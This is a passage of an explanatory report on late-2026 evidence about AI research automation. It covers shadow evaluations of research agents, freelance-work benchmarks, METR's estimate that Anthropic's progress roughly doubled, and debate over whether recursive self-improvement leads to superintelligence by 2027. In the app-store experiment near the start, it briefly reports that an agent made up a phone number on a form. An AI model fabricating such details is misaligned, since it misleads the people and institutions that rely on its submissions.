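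To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 had caused the poor result, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's agent software. This agent did better by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

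Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These biases probably don't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer also rejected the papers and both papers broke the page limit.

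The lack of a human comparison is a bigger problem. The original authors had months and far more computing power, and no human researcher tried to answer the same questions in six days. Many good researchers might also have failed to produce a NeurIPS paper in that time, although they should at least have used the whole budget. The team also could not properly test Anthropic's stronger model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The study is good evidence about what widely available agents could do in mid-2026, but a single round of tests can't show how fast they are improving.

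### Apps and enormous software projects

An overlapping team got much better results in an earlier experiment with an older model. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. This was the first of their *open-world evaluations*, in which researchers give an agent a long, messy real-world task and study a few runs closely instead of scoring hundreds. The agent had to write and sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and pass Apple's review. It needed avoidable help once, when it lost track of where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for one of the forms.

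The app is now in the store. The experiment cost about $1,000. Roughly $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Kapoor and colleagues say that one success in such a demonstration shows that something is possible, but not how often it would work.

Publishing an app is messy, but it isn't very open-ended. Apple accepts or rejects the app, and the next step is clear at each stage. Real-world complications alone therefore don't explain why the research agents failed. They had no comparable signal that their work was good enough, and they couldn't work out how to respond when their AI reviewers said it wasn't.

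Greenblatt estimated an even larger contrast within software, between METR's task set and tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas, such as writing a faster replacement for an existing program. As of March 2026, Greenblatt estimated, AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on the easily verified tasks, and a factor of well over 100 was plausible. Greenblatt had previously expected a factor of about four. Greenblatt put the 50% horizon on these tasks somewhere between a month and several years, but thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

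The estimate rests partly on Greenblatt's own trials. In two software projects that might take people 3 to 30 person-years, AI agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code was low quality. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, the agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. The large factor therefore depends on a task being easy to check and also having obvious ideas to try.

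This is a personal estimate from a few demonstrations and can't replace a measurement. It suggests, as sceptics argue, that an AI can work for months on one kind of project and still make bad decisions on another. But Greenblatt took the same results as evidence that AI was more capable than expected, and raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

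### Tests on paid work

Unlike most benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that clients paid for. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each on average. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

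The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in late 2025. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, ahead of 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. That is more than a sixfold increase in about eight months, on work that people have to judge. Some of the gain may have come from better software around the models, since Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models also had stronger agent frameworks. Still, the best model in July failed to match the professional on five projects out of six.

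OpenAI's GDPval covers a range of digital professional tasks outside coding. OpenAI designed it for expert reviewers to grade by hand, so repeating it is slow and expensive. Kapoor and colleagues point out that many of the scores in circulation come from GDPval-AA, in which a language model does the grading. Those scores reflect a language model's judgment of the work and shouldn't be read as the judgment of experts.

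In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job from start to finish. An architect, for example, has to find out what the client wants, notice when the brief makes no sense and deal with the consequences later. The Remote Labor Index is a good test of work that is hard to grade automatically, but because its tasks come with a brief, it is a weaker test of work that nobody has yet specified.

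### The case that open-ended work is catching up

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics mistake AI's weaker performance on harder-to-verify tasks for a lack of improvement. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on these tasks, and expects four more years of existing trends to make it superhuman at many of them.

One of Todd's examples is Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test of philosophical judgement made by Redwood Research. It compares the scores that AI models and experts give to more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. METR (2026) included LMCA in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release.

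Another test measures research taste by having a model design experiments for improving an AI system. Designs score higher if they achieve the same result with less computing power. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. On a demanding legal benchmark from the legal software company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

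These examples make it difficult to argue that progress stops where automatic checking does. But they are less open-ended than they first appear. In the test of research taste, the model still has a number to improve, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as a worthwhile result. LMCA tests whether a model can evaluate someone else's argument. Todd also mentions the growing sales of partly AI-written books, but sales show that people will buy the books, not how well AI writes.

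Results in mathematics further support the case for catching up. In AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system, a language model proposes programs and a computer scores them. Kirgis and colleagues note that it produced improvements on mathematical and computing tasks. In 2026, AI went further and solved open mathematical problems.

A proof of a famous conjecture may need an idea that nobody has had before, so the solutions are good evidence against the claim that AI can only apply known methods. But mathematicians had already chosen the problems and agreed on what a solution would look like, and a proof is much easier to check than to find. The solutions therefore show that AI can have new ideas when it has a clear target, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can choose the target. Similarly, in the shadow evaluations, the agents' first ideas impressed the reviewers but their later decisions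 did not.

In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

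Developers might close the gap by making open-ended work easier to check. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewer found many of the same faults as the human experts. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts as the score in reinforcement learning. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, because both papers deserved rejection. The AI reviewer was also too generous, mostly returning "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

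### How to tell whether the gap is closing

Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of the lag. Greenblatt put the time horizon on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies at a half to a third of the horizon on METR's tasks, which is about a twentieth of the horizon on the software tasks that are easiest to verify. The horizon on the easiest-to-verify tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times the horizon on internal tasks, a gap of between five and six doublings. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, company work is 19 to 21 months behind, close to Todd's figure of a couple of years.

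The result depends heavily on the assumption that both improve at the same rate. Greenblatt thinks AI's taste and judgement are improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to act as an agent. If the horizon on ordinary company work doubled only every 7.2 months, it would take more than three years to reach today's horizon on the easiest tasks, which would be much longer by then. The lag may also be larger than these figures suggest. Naam later compared METR's trend with company data, at 80% success, and found that the gap was far bigger than a factor of two or three and had grown during 2026.

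More shadow evaluations would be the most direct test, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to run them on more papers and with stronger models. It would help if human researchers attempted the same questions with the same deadline, and if graders didn't know which papers came from AI. If the AI papers were then accepted about as often as the human ones, the gap in this kind of research would have largely closed. The gap would be widening if papers from several generations of models kept being rejected while the models' time horizons on verifiable tasks grew tenfold a year.

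As a simpler test, METR could ask each new model to design evaluations and count how many METR's staff would use. In November, the count was zero. If LMCA scores levelled off below the experts' before mid-2028, the date given by Todd's extrapolation, that would count against the view that harder-to-verify skills are only a couple of years behind. A rise in the Remote Labor Index would be stronger evidence about paid work if the same agent also succeeded nearly every time on the kinds of project it could do, because a client who has to check every result for hidden mistakes may save little by using the agent.

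## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The second step in the roadmaps is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which each AI model helps its makers build the next one sooner. People in this debate disagree about how much AI helps with AI research and whether that help will keep growing, but few still deny that it helps.

AI's contribution to research has to keep growing because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research. If the next improvement of the same size takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it takes three times as much work, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows down even though AI is helping more than before.

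Critics argue that AI's ability to speed up AI research will probably be limited by research steps that AI can't do and by a shortage of computing power for experiments. In its September 2026 report on research automation, OpenAI also wrote that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks, and that computing power might matter more as other obstacles shrink.

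### Amdahl's law

The objection about unautomated steps has an exact form. It bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program if part of it has to run one step at a time. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work in a ten-day research project 12 times faster, those eight days shrink to two thirds of a day, but the other two days remain. The project then takes 2.67 days, which is 3.75 times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the project would still take two days, so the speed-up can't exceed 5 times.

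| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share goes 12 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7 | 20 |
| 99% | 10.8 | 100 |

Sceptics can point to the 80% row, where even an infinitely fast AI adds little to what a 12-fold one achieves. Proponents expect each new model to take over some of the work its predecessor couldn't do, and they can point to the last column, where going from 80% to 95% raises the limit from 5 to 20. Amdahl's law gives the limit for one level of automation but doesn't predict how long research will stay at that level. A sceptic therefore has to argue that a sizeable part of research will remain hard to automate for years. The obvious candidate is judgement about which problems and results matter, since that is where the agents in the shadow evaluations failed. This also fits OpenAI's September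 data, which show that its researchers had handed agents more of every kind of work since January, but that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced.

The formula also assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but people change the mix when part of their work gets faster. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tested this with a figure from Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the other work would have limited code output to twice its old level, even if coding took no time. The eightfold rise suggests that the proportions can change, unless much of the new code is of little use.

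Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input always helps, but by less and less. With half the time on coding, it gives

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa then varied how easily code can substitute for other research work, and the estimated uplift stayed within about 3% of 2.83 over a wide range. The quality of the code affects the estimate more. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become that much longer per task, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2. Staff may also be writing programs that nobody would have bothered with before. Kwa's METR colleagues, for example, have a web page for watching long agent runs and a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Kwa settled on an uplift of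 about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and noted that others at METR disagree.

### Computing power for experiments

An uplift of 2.5 for researchers doesn't make AI progress 2.5 times faster, because somebody has to run the experiments, and experiments need chips. Much of the current argument uses a small model by Ryan Greenblatt, published in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It has two steps:

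algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

overall AI progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

Every quantity is a multiple of its normal level. The final third represents the extra computing power in each new training run, which grows at its usual rate whatever the researchers do. "Labour" means serial speed, so a value of 4 means that AI is worth as much to the company as having every employee work four times as fast, meetings and thinking included.

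At that value, with experimental compute unchanged, algorithmic progress is about 2.15 times as fast as normal and overall progress about 1.75 times. Doubling the speed of overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3. Greenblatt is uncertain about the exponents and thinks the one on labour could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Over that range, a fourfold uplift makes overall progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

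Other people's conversions differ even more. By Greenblatt's account, the AI Futures Project's model requires an uplift of about 8 to double overall progress. Cotra puts it at around 10, because a company that has already had months of faster progress has also used up ideas faster and needs more help to keep the new pace. Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, ten times the 4 in its staff survey. Greenblatt thought that requirement far too high. A company whose staff report an uplift of 10 may therefore have already doubled its overall progress or still be far from doing so, depending on which conversion is right.

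By the same formula, if a new model doubles the speed of research labour but experimental compute stays the same, algorithmic research goes only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times faster. The loop then speeds up only if the next improvement takes less than 1.46 times as much work as the last one. More efficient algorithms can partly make up for the fixed compute by letting a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

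Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a method introduced in 2019 that reduces the memory a language model needs. Its inventors tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not much of a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Epoch AI says that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of such methods, and much of the rest from better training data rather than better algorithms. Existing estimates of software progress could be wrong by nearly a factor of ten. If progress depends on large-scale tests, a laboratory staffed by AI systems would still spend much of its time waiting for chips.

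An episode at OpenAI shows how much demand there is for processors. In August the company restricted where its Astra model could run, and within a week the number of processors assigned to one class of Astra training experiments fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting.

Kwa responds to the compute objection by pointing out that compute is tripling every year. Since 3^0.45 is about 1.6, this growth alone raises the input to research by about 60% a year, before any speedup from AI. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, the total input would be about five times larger.

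### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these estimates are based on the inputs to research. Anthropic let METR look at the output as well, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is now the main evidence that AI is speeding up a leading laboratory as a whole. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time researchers inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's access was limited and did not include unrestricted use of unreleased models.

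The central figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

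Other reasonable ways to analyse the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If the trend includes models from every developer, the figure is 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes further progress hard to measure. So a substantial speed-up is likely, but its size is not well established.

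METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the first rise in late 2025. On METR's account, AI achieved the speed-up by helping people and had not yet replaced them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

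Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts. The public therefore can't see METR's reasons for its conclusion on the question sceptics care about most.

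METR disclosed two other things that bear on how far to trust its result. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Neither suggests that the result is wrong. METR also acknowledged that criticising the redactions could lose it access in future, which gave it a reason to be polite.

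Anthropic's own statements have moved towards METR's figure. In August the company acknowledged in its public risk report that AI had brought a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling. It based this on what it expected from future models rather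 than on what it had observed.

The result surprised people who already expected fast progress. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### How a doubling became a date in 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project used the estimate to move its forecasts earlier. Lifland and colleagues first isolated AI's effect, estimating that it had raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. A simple calculation roughly agrees, since the measured rate is 90% above the old one and 80% of that increase is 72%. By Greenblatt's formula, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a labour uplift of about 3.7, so the estimate is a much stronger claim than saying that staff are 1.7 times as productive.

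An AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. It is also far ahead of what the team expected in August, when even Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of reaching it by November. The team then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
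|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth of self-reported staff uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
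| Keep only runs of the full model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method is the hardest for sceptics to dismiss because it assumes only that the past year's pace continues, without accelerating, until AI has the judgement of the best human researchers. The methods based on staff uplift and on Anthropic's automation figures also leave out further speed-up from automation. A critic who rejects the feedback loop still has to explain why the present pace won't last another year.

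Davidson's model, by contrast, assumes that AI progress can accelerate without more chips, which is the point in dispute. The last row has a different weakness. The team's model can run thousands of times with different settings, and the forecasters kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Few runs did, so either one of the unusual settings is right or the model lacks something that happened in reality. If part of the acceleration had another cause, the matching runs will overstate AI's contribution and predict too early a date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

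The six dates are also less independent than they look. Nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's index or what Anthropic's staff reported about themselves, so a mistake about one company would shift most of the dates.

### Tadepalli's case against the 2027 date

Two weeks after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, Karthik Tadepalli took much of it back in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Part of the objection is that automating AI research may not lead quickly to expertise in other fields, and the rest concerns what happened at Anthropic.

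METR excluded faster growth in training compute as a main cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. If a company doubled its experimental compute relative to trend, Greenblatt's formula would give a 1.24-fold increase in overall progress without any help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly added more experimental compute than usual, because giving researchers more chips is more worthwhile when they can test more ideas per week.

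A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), concludes that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration if Anthropic scaled its experimental compute in proportion to AI uplift. Under Greenblatt's formula, for example, overall progress reaches 1.9 times its normal speed if labour uplift and experimental compute both rise to 2.35 times their normal levels. The labour uplift alone would raise it to only 1.4 times, so AI accounts for 0.4 of the 0.9 gained, or 44%. Without extra experimental compute, reaching 1.9 times would require a labour uplift of 4.7 times.

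The argument makes METR's measurement easier to believe. An uplift of 2.35 is close to Kwa's estimate from the code data, while 4.7 is well above it. But Tadepalli inferred the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and no public figures show it. A proponent can also reply that if AI uplift led Anthropic to buy the chips, AI was still the underlying cause. That may be true of the past year, but it helps less with a forecast, because a company can double the share of its chips used for experiments only so many times before none are left to reassign.

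Tadepalli also criticizes the staff's own reports. METR described informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees used emoji to report how much the latest model sped them up. In October 2026 the figure reached 12. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra pointed out that 12 is close to the uplift of about 10 needed to explain the acceleration, and Tadepalli's own explainer had used 7.

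To test the figure of 7, Tadepalli asked what a company should be willing to give up for it. Adding people helps less than making the same people faster, because they have to coordinate and they get in one another's way. If output grows with the square root of headcount, a 7-fold speed-up is worth as much as 7², or 49, times as many staff. Anthropic could then dismiss all but one in 49 of its researchers, or 98%, and be no worse off with AI than with everyone and no AI. The corresponding figure for compute comes from Greenblatt's exponents:

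share of compute kept = 7^(−0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.09

Anthropic would therefore rather lose 91% of its experimental compute than its frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade. At an uplift of 12, the first trade would be worth more than 99% of the staff.

OpenAI put a question of this kind to its own researchers. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The same arithmetic turns these answers into uplifts:

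from headcount: 1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.29

from compute: (1 / 0.7)^(0.45/0.55) ≈ 1.34

Both questions yield an uplift of about 1.3, which speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much.

The comparison weakens the figure of 12 less than it first appears to, because OpenAI asked about the gain over GPT-5.2, which was already a useful coding model, while the Anthropic polls may have measured the gain over working with no AI. However, a late-2025 model is about the right baseline for explaining an acceleration that began in October 2025. The square root is also an assumption. If output grew with headcount to the power of 0.7 instead, a 7-fold speed-up would offset the loss of 94% of the staff, and OpenAI's 40% would imply an uplift of 1.4. Neither the change of baseline nor the change of exponent is enough to support the figure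 of 7. A more serious doubt is whether anyone can answer such a question well, since few researchers have seen a laboratory keep working after losing 40% of its people.

There are other reasons to discount self-reports. In METR's experiment in early 2025, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Tools and users have both improved since then, but users may still misjudge how much AI affects their speed. When METR (2026) surveyed users in the spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who know this research well, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

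Much of the confusion comes from the word "uplift". Greenblatt distinguishes the serial speed-up in the formula from how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The second can be very large because people now use AI for work that wouldn't be worth doing without it. Tadepalli wrote the METR explainer in eight hours and thinks it would otherwise have taken a full working week. That would be a fivefold speed-up on this task, but Tadepalli doesn't claim to be five times as productive in general.

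### Results from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar speedup should be visible at the other two leading laboratories. Both have published figures, but neither measured quite the same thing.

OpenAI mostly measured what its agents do. In its November report, it estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model for users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and the heaviest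 users reached $23,000.

These numbers show rapid automation, but they don't measure how much faster research has become. Even if all research consisted of tasks like these and agents completed their 46% instantly, the remaining 54% would limit the speed-up to a factor of 1.85, by Amdahl's law. Partial help with the other tasks would raise the limit, while the time people spend briefing agents and checking their results would reduce the gain. In the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI to judge success in that report and excluded cases with an uncertain outcome. The company also found that each researcher was running more experiments than ever, but cautioned that its computing power had grown a great deal too. Tadepalli makes the same point about Anthropic.

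Google DeepMind measured the capability of its models over time, as METR did at Anthropic, but got a different result. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

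Less than two months later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and "recursive self-improvement" can mean anything from automatic bug fixes to AI-designed training methods. Both statements may still be true. If research keeps getting harder, a company might need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace, and its index would show a straight line.

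| Company | What it or METR measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the previous 19 months | 1.9 times as fast |
| OpenAI | Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete unaided | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| OpenAI | What researchers would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2 | 30% of compute or 40% of headcount |
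| Google DeepMind | Growth of an internal capability index | Steady, with no significant speed-up |

Anthropic may be ahead. Its staff may have better models, or may have changed their working habits sooner. It may also have moved more chips into experiments over the same period. The choice of models matters too, because METR's trend included unreleased ones. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump in the spring of 2026 and an unchanged pace otherwise. Each company also built its own index, so a change in the slope of one can't be compared exactly with a change in another.

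Google DeepMind's recent models have caught up with those of its rivals on public benchmarks. Six months earlier, many observers, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting the company as a frontier laboratory because they expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Tadepalli also argues that if AI assistance already decided the race, the company with the weaker assistants should have fallen further behind, but concedes that a gap between the unreleased models probably remains. The catch-up is evidence against one laboratory already having an unreachable lead in self-improvement. It is much weaker evidence about how fast the leader is moving, because a follower can also copy published methods and buy more chips.

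## Experiments, data and construction that intelligence cannot skip

*AI 2027* predicts a superhuman AI researcher in August 2027 and superintelligence four months later, in December. METR's findings at Anthropic concern only the work before that gap. As Tadepalli points out, the AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as another milestone of AI research, so any sign of faster research brings both dates forward. People with long timelines usually reject that link. They can accept every number in METR's assessment and keep their forecasts, because METR studied how far AI has automated AI research, not whether the resulting AI would also master medicine, law or engineering.

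### Data that nobody has collected yet

One objection is that better reasoning can't replace data that don't exist, and that such data build up only at the speed of the outside world. AI research is unusually convenient for an AI to work on because its experiments run on computers, leave complete records and often finish within days. By contrast, doctors need patients to take a drug for about a year to find out whether it slows a lung disease. Engineers studying how a new alloy ages have to wait or trust an accelerated test that may mislead them. Some skills have never been written down. An experienced machinist may hear that a tool is wearing out, but few workshops record the sound and what happened next.

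Proponents can point to human experts, who learn from far fewer examples than today's models. If automated AI research produced a method that learned as efficiently as a trainee surgeon, existing records might be enough for many fields. Copies of an AI could also pool their experience. Ten thousand copies, each working 2,000 hours a year, would gather 20 million hours of practice annually. But pooling doesn't help when outcomes take years to appear. Firms and hospitals also have to give an AI real work before it can learn from that work, so the third step in the roadmaps partly depends on the fourth, the spread of AI products.

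### Erdil and Besiroglu's longer timeline

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Erdil was then a researcher at Epoch AI and later founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, with Tamay Besiroglu. When Patel asked them on his podcast when AI would be able to replace a remote worker, Erdil answered around 2045, while Besiroglu was "a little bit more bullish".

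No benchmark measures the ability to do every remote job, so Erdil extrapolates revenue. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. Buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024. Growing from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes between seven and eight doublings, or as many years if revenue doubles annually. Erdil expects growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil puts the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at about 30%.

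The roadmaps get earlier dates from a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly that progress accelerates sharply without many more chips. Erdil gives roughly a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for a few months in the next decade while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. One reason for the low estimate is the shortage of computing power and data for experiments. Another is that a researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, so AI research shouldn't be much easier to automate than remote work in general. Erdil calls these arguments "not very strong".

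Erdil also expects AI workers to need a lot of computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. Erdil assumes that on the hardest remaining tasks, AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. If each brain performs 10^15 operations per second, humanity's total is about 8 × 10^24. NVIDIA's data-centre chips supplied 4 × 10^21 at the end of 2024, or one two-thousandth of that.

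Erdil calculates that computing power will be well past that of all human brains combined in 20 years, assuming present trends in chip prices and spending of $10 trillion a year. The date depends heavily on the growth rate. If total computing power tripled every year, the rate Kwa gives for AI compute, it would match that of all human brains in about seven years, near the end of 2031. The estimate for a single brain is also rough, but at that growth rate a tenfold error would move the date by only about two years.

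Evidence from 2026 counts against Erdil's view that AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of the short research tasks they were given, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched professionals on about a sixth of freelance projects. The freelance projects are much longer, so this is a loose comparison, but AI research seems closer to being automated. The same gap supports Erdil's broader position, since skill at AI research has not yet come with equal skill at animation or architecture. The tenfold acceleration hasn't happened either, since METR found only about a doubling at Anthropic.

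Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to transform the economy, but they reverse the roadmaps' order. They think broad automation has to come first, because it would pay for the chips, data and factories that make faster AI progress possible. A common reply to Erdil is that this order gives too little weight to speed and intelligence. If everyone had thought fifty times more slowly, technology would surely have advanced more slowly, even in fields where people had to wait for experiments. This is a persuasive argument that faster thinking would speed up progress, but it leaves open how much faster a field would move if its experiments still took a year.

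### Amodei's century of biology in a decade

The best-known estimate of that speed-up comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei predicts that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. The five to ten years begin when "powerful AI" exists, meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratories through a computer. Amodei expects this to include cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan.

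Amodei also lists what would hold such a system back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
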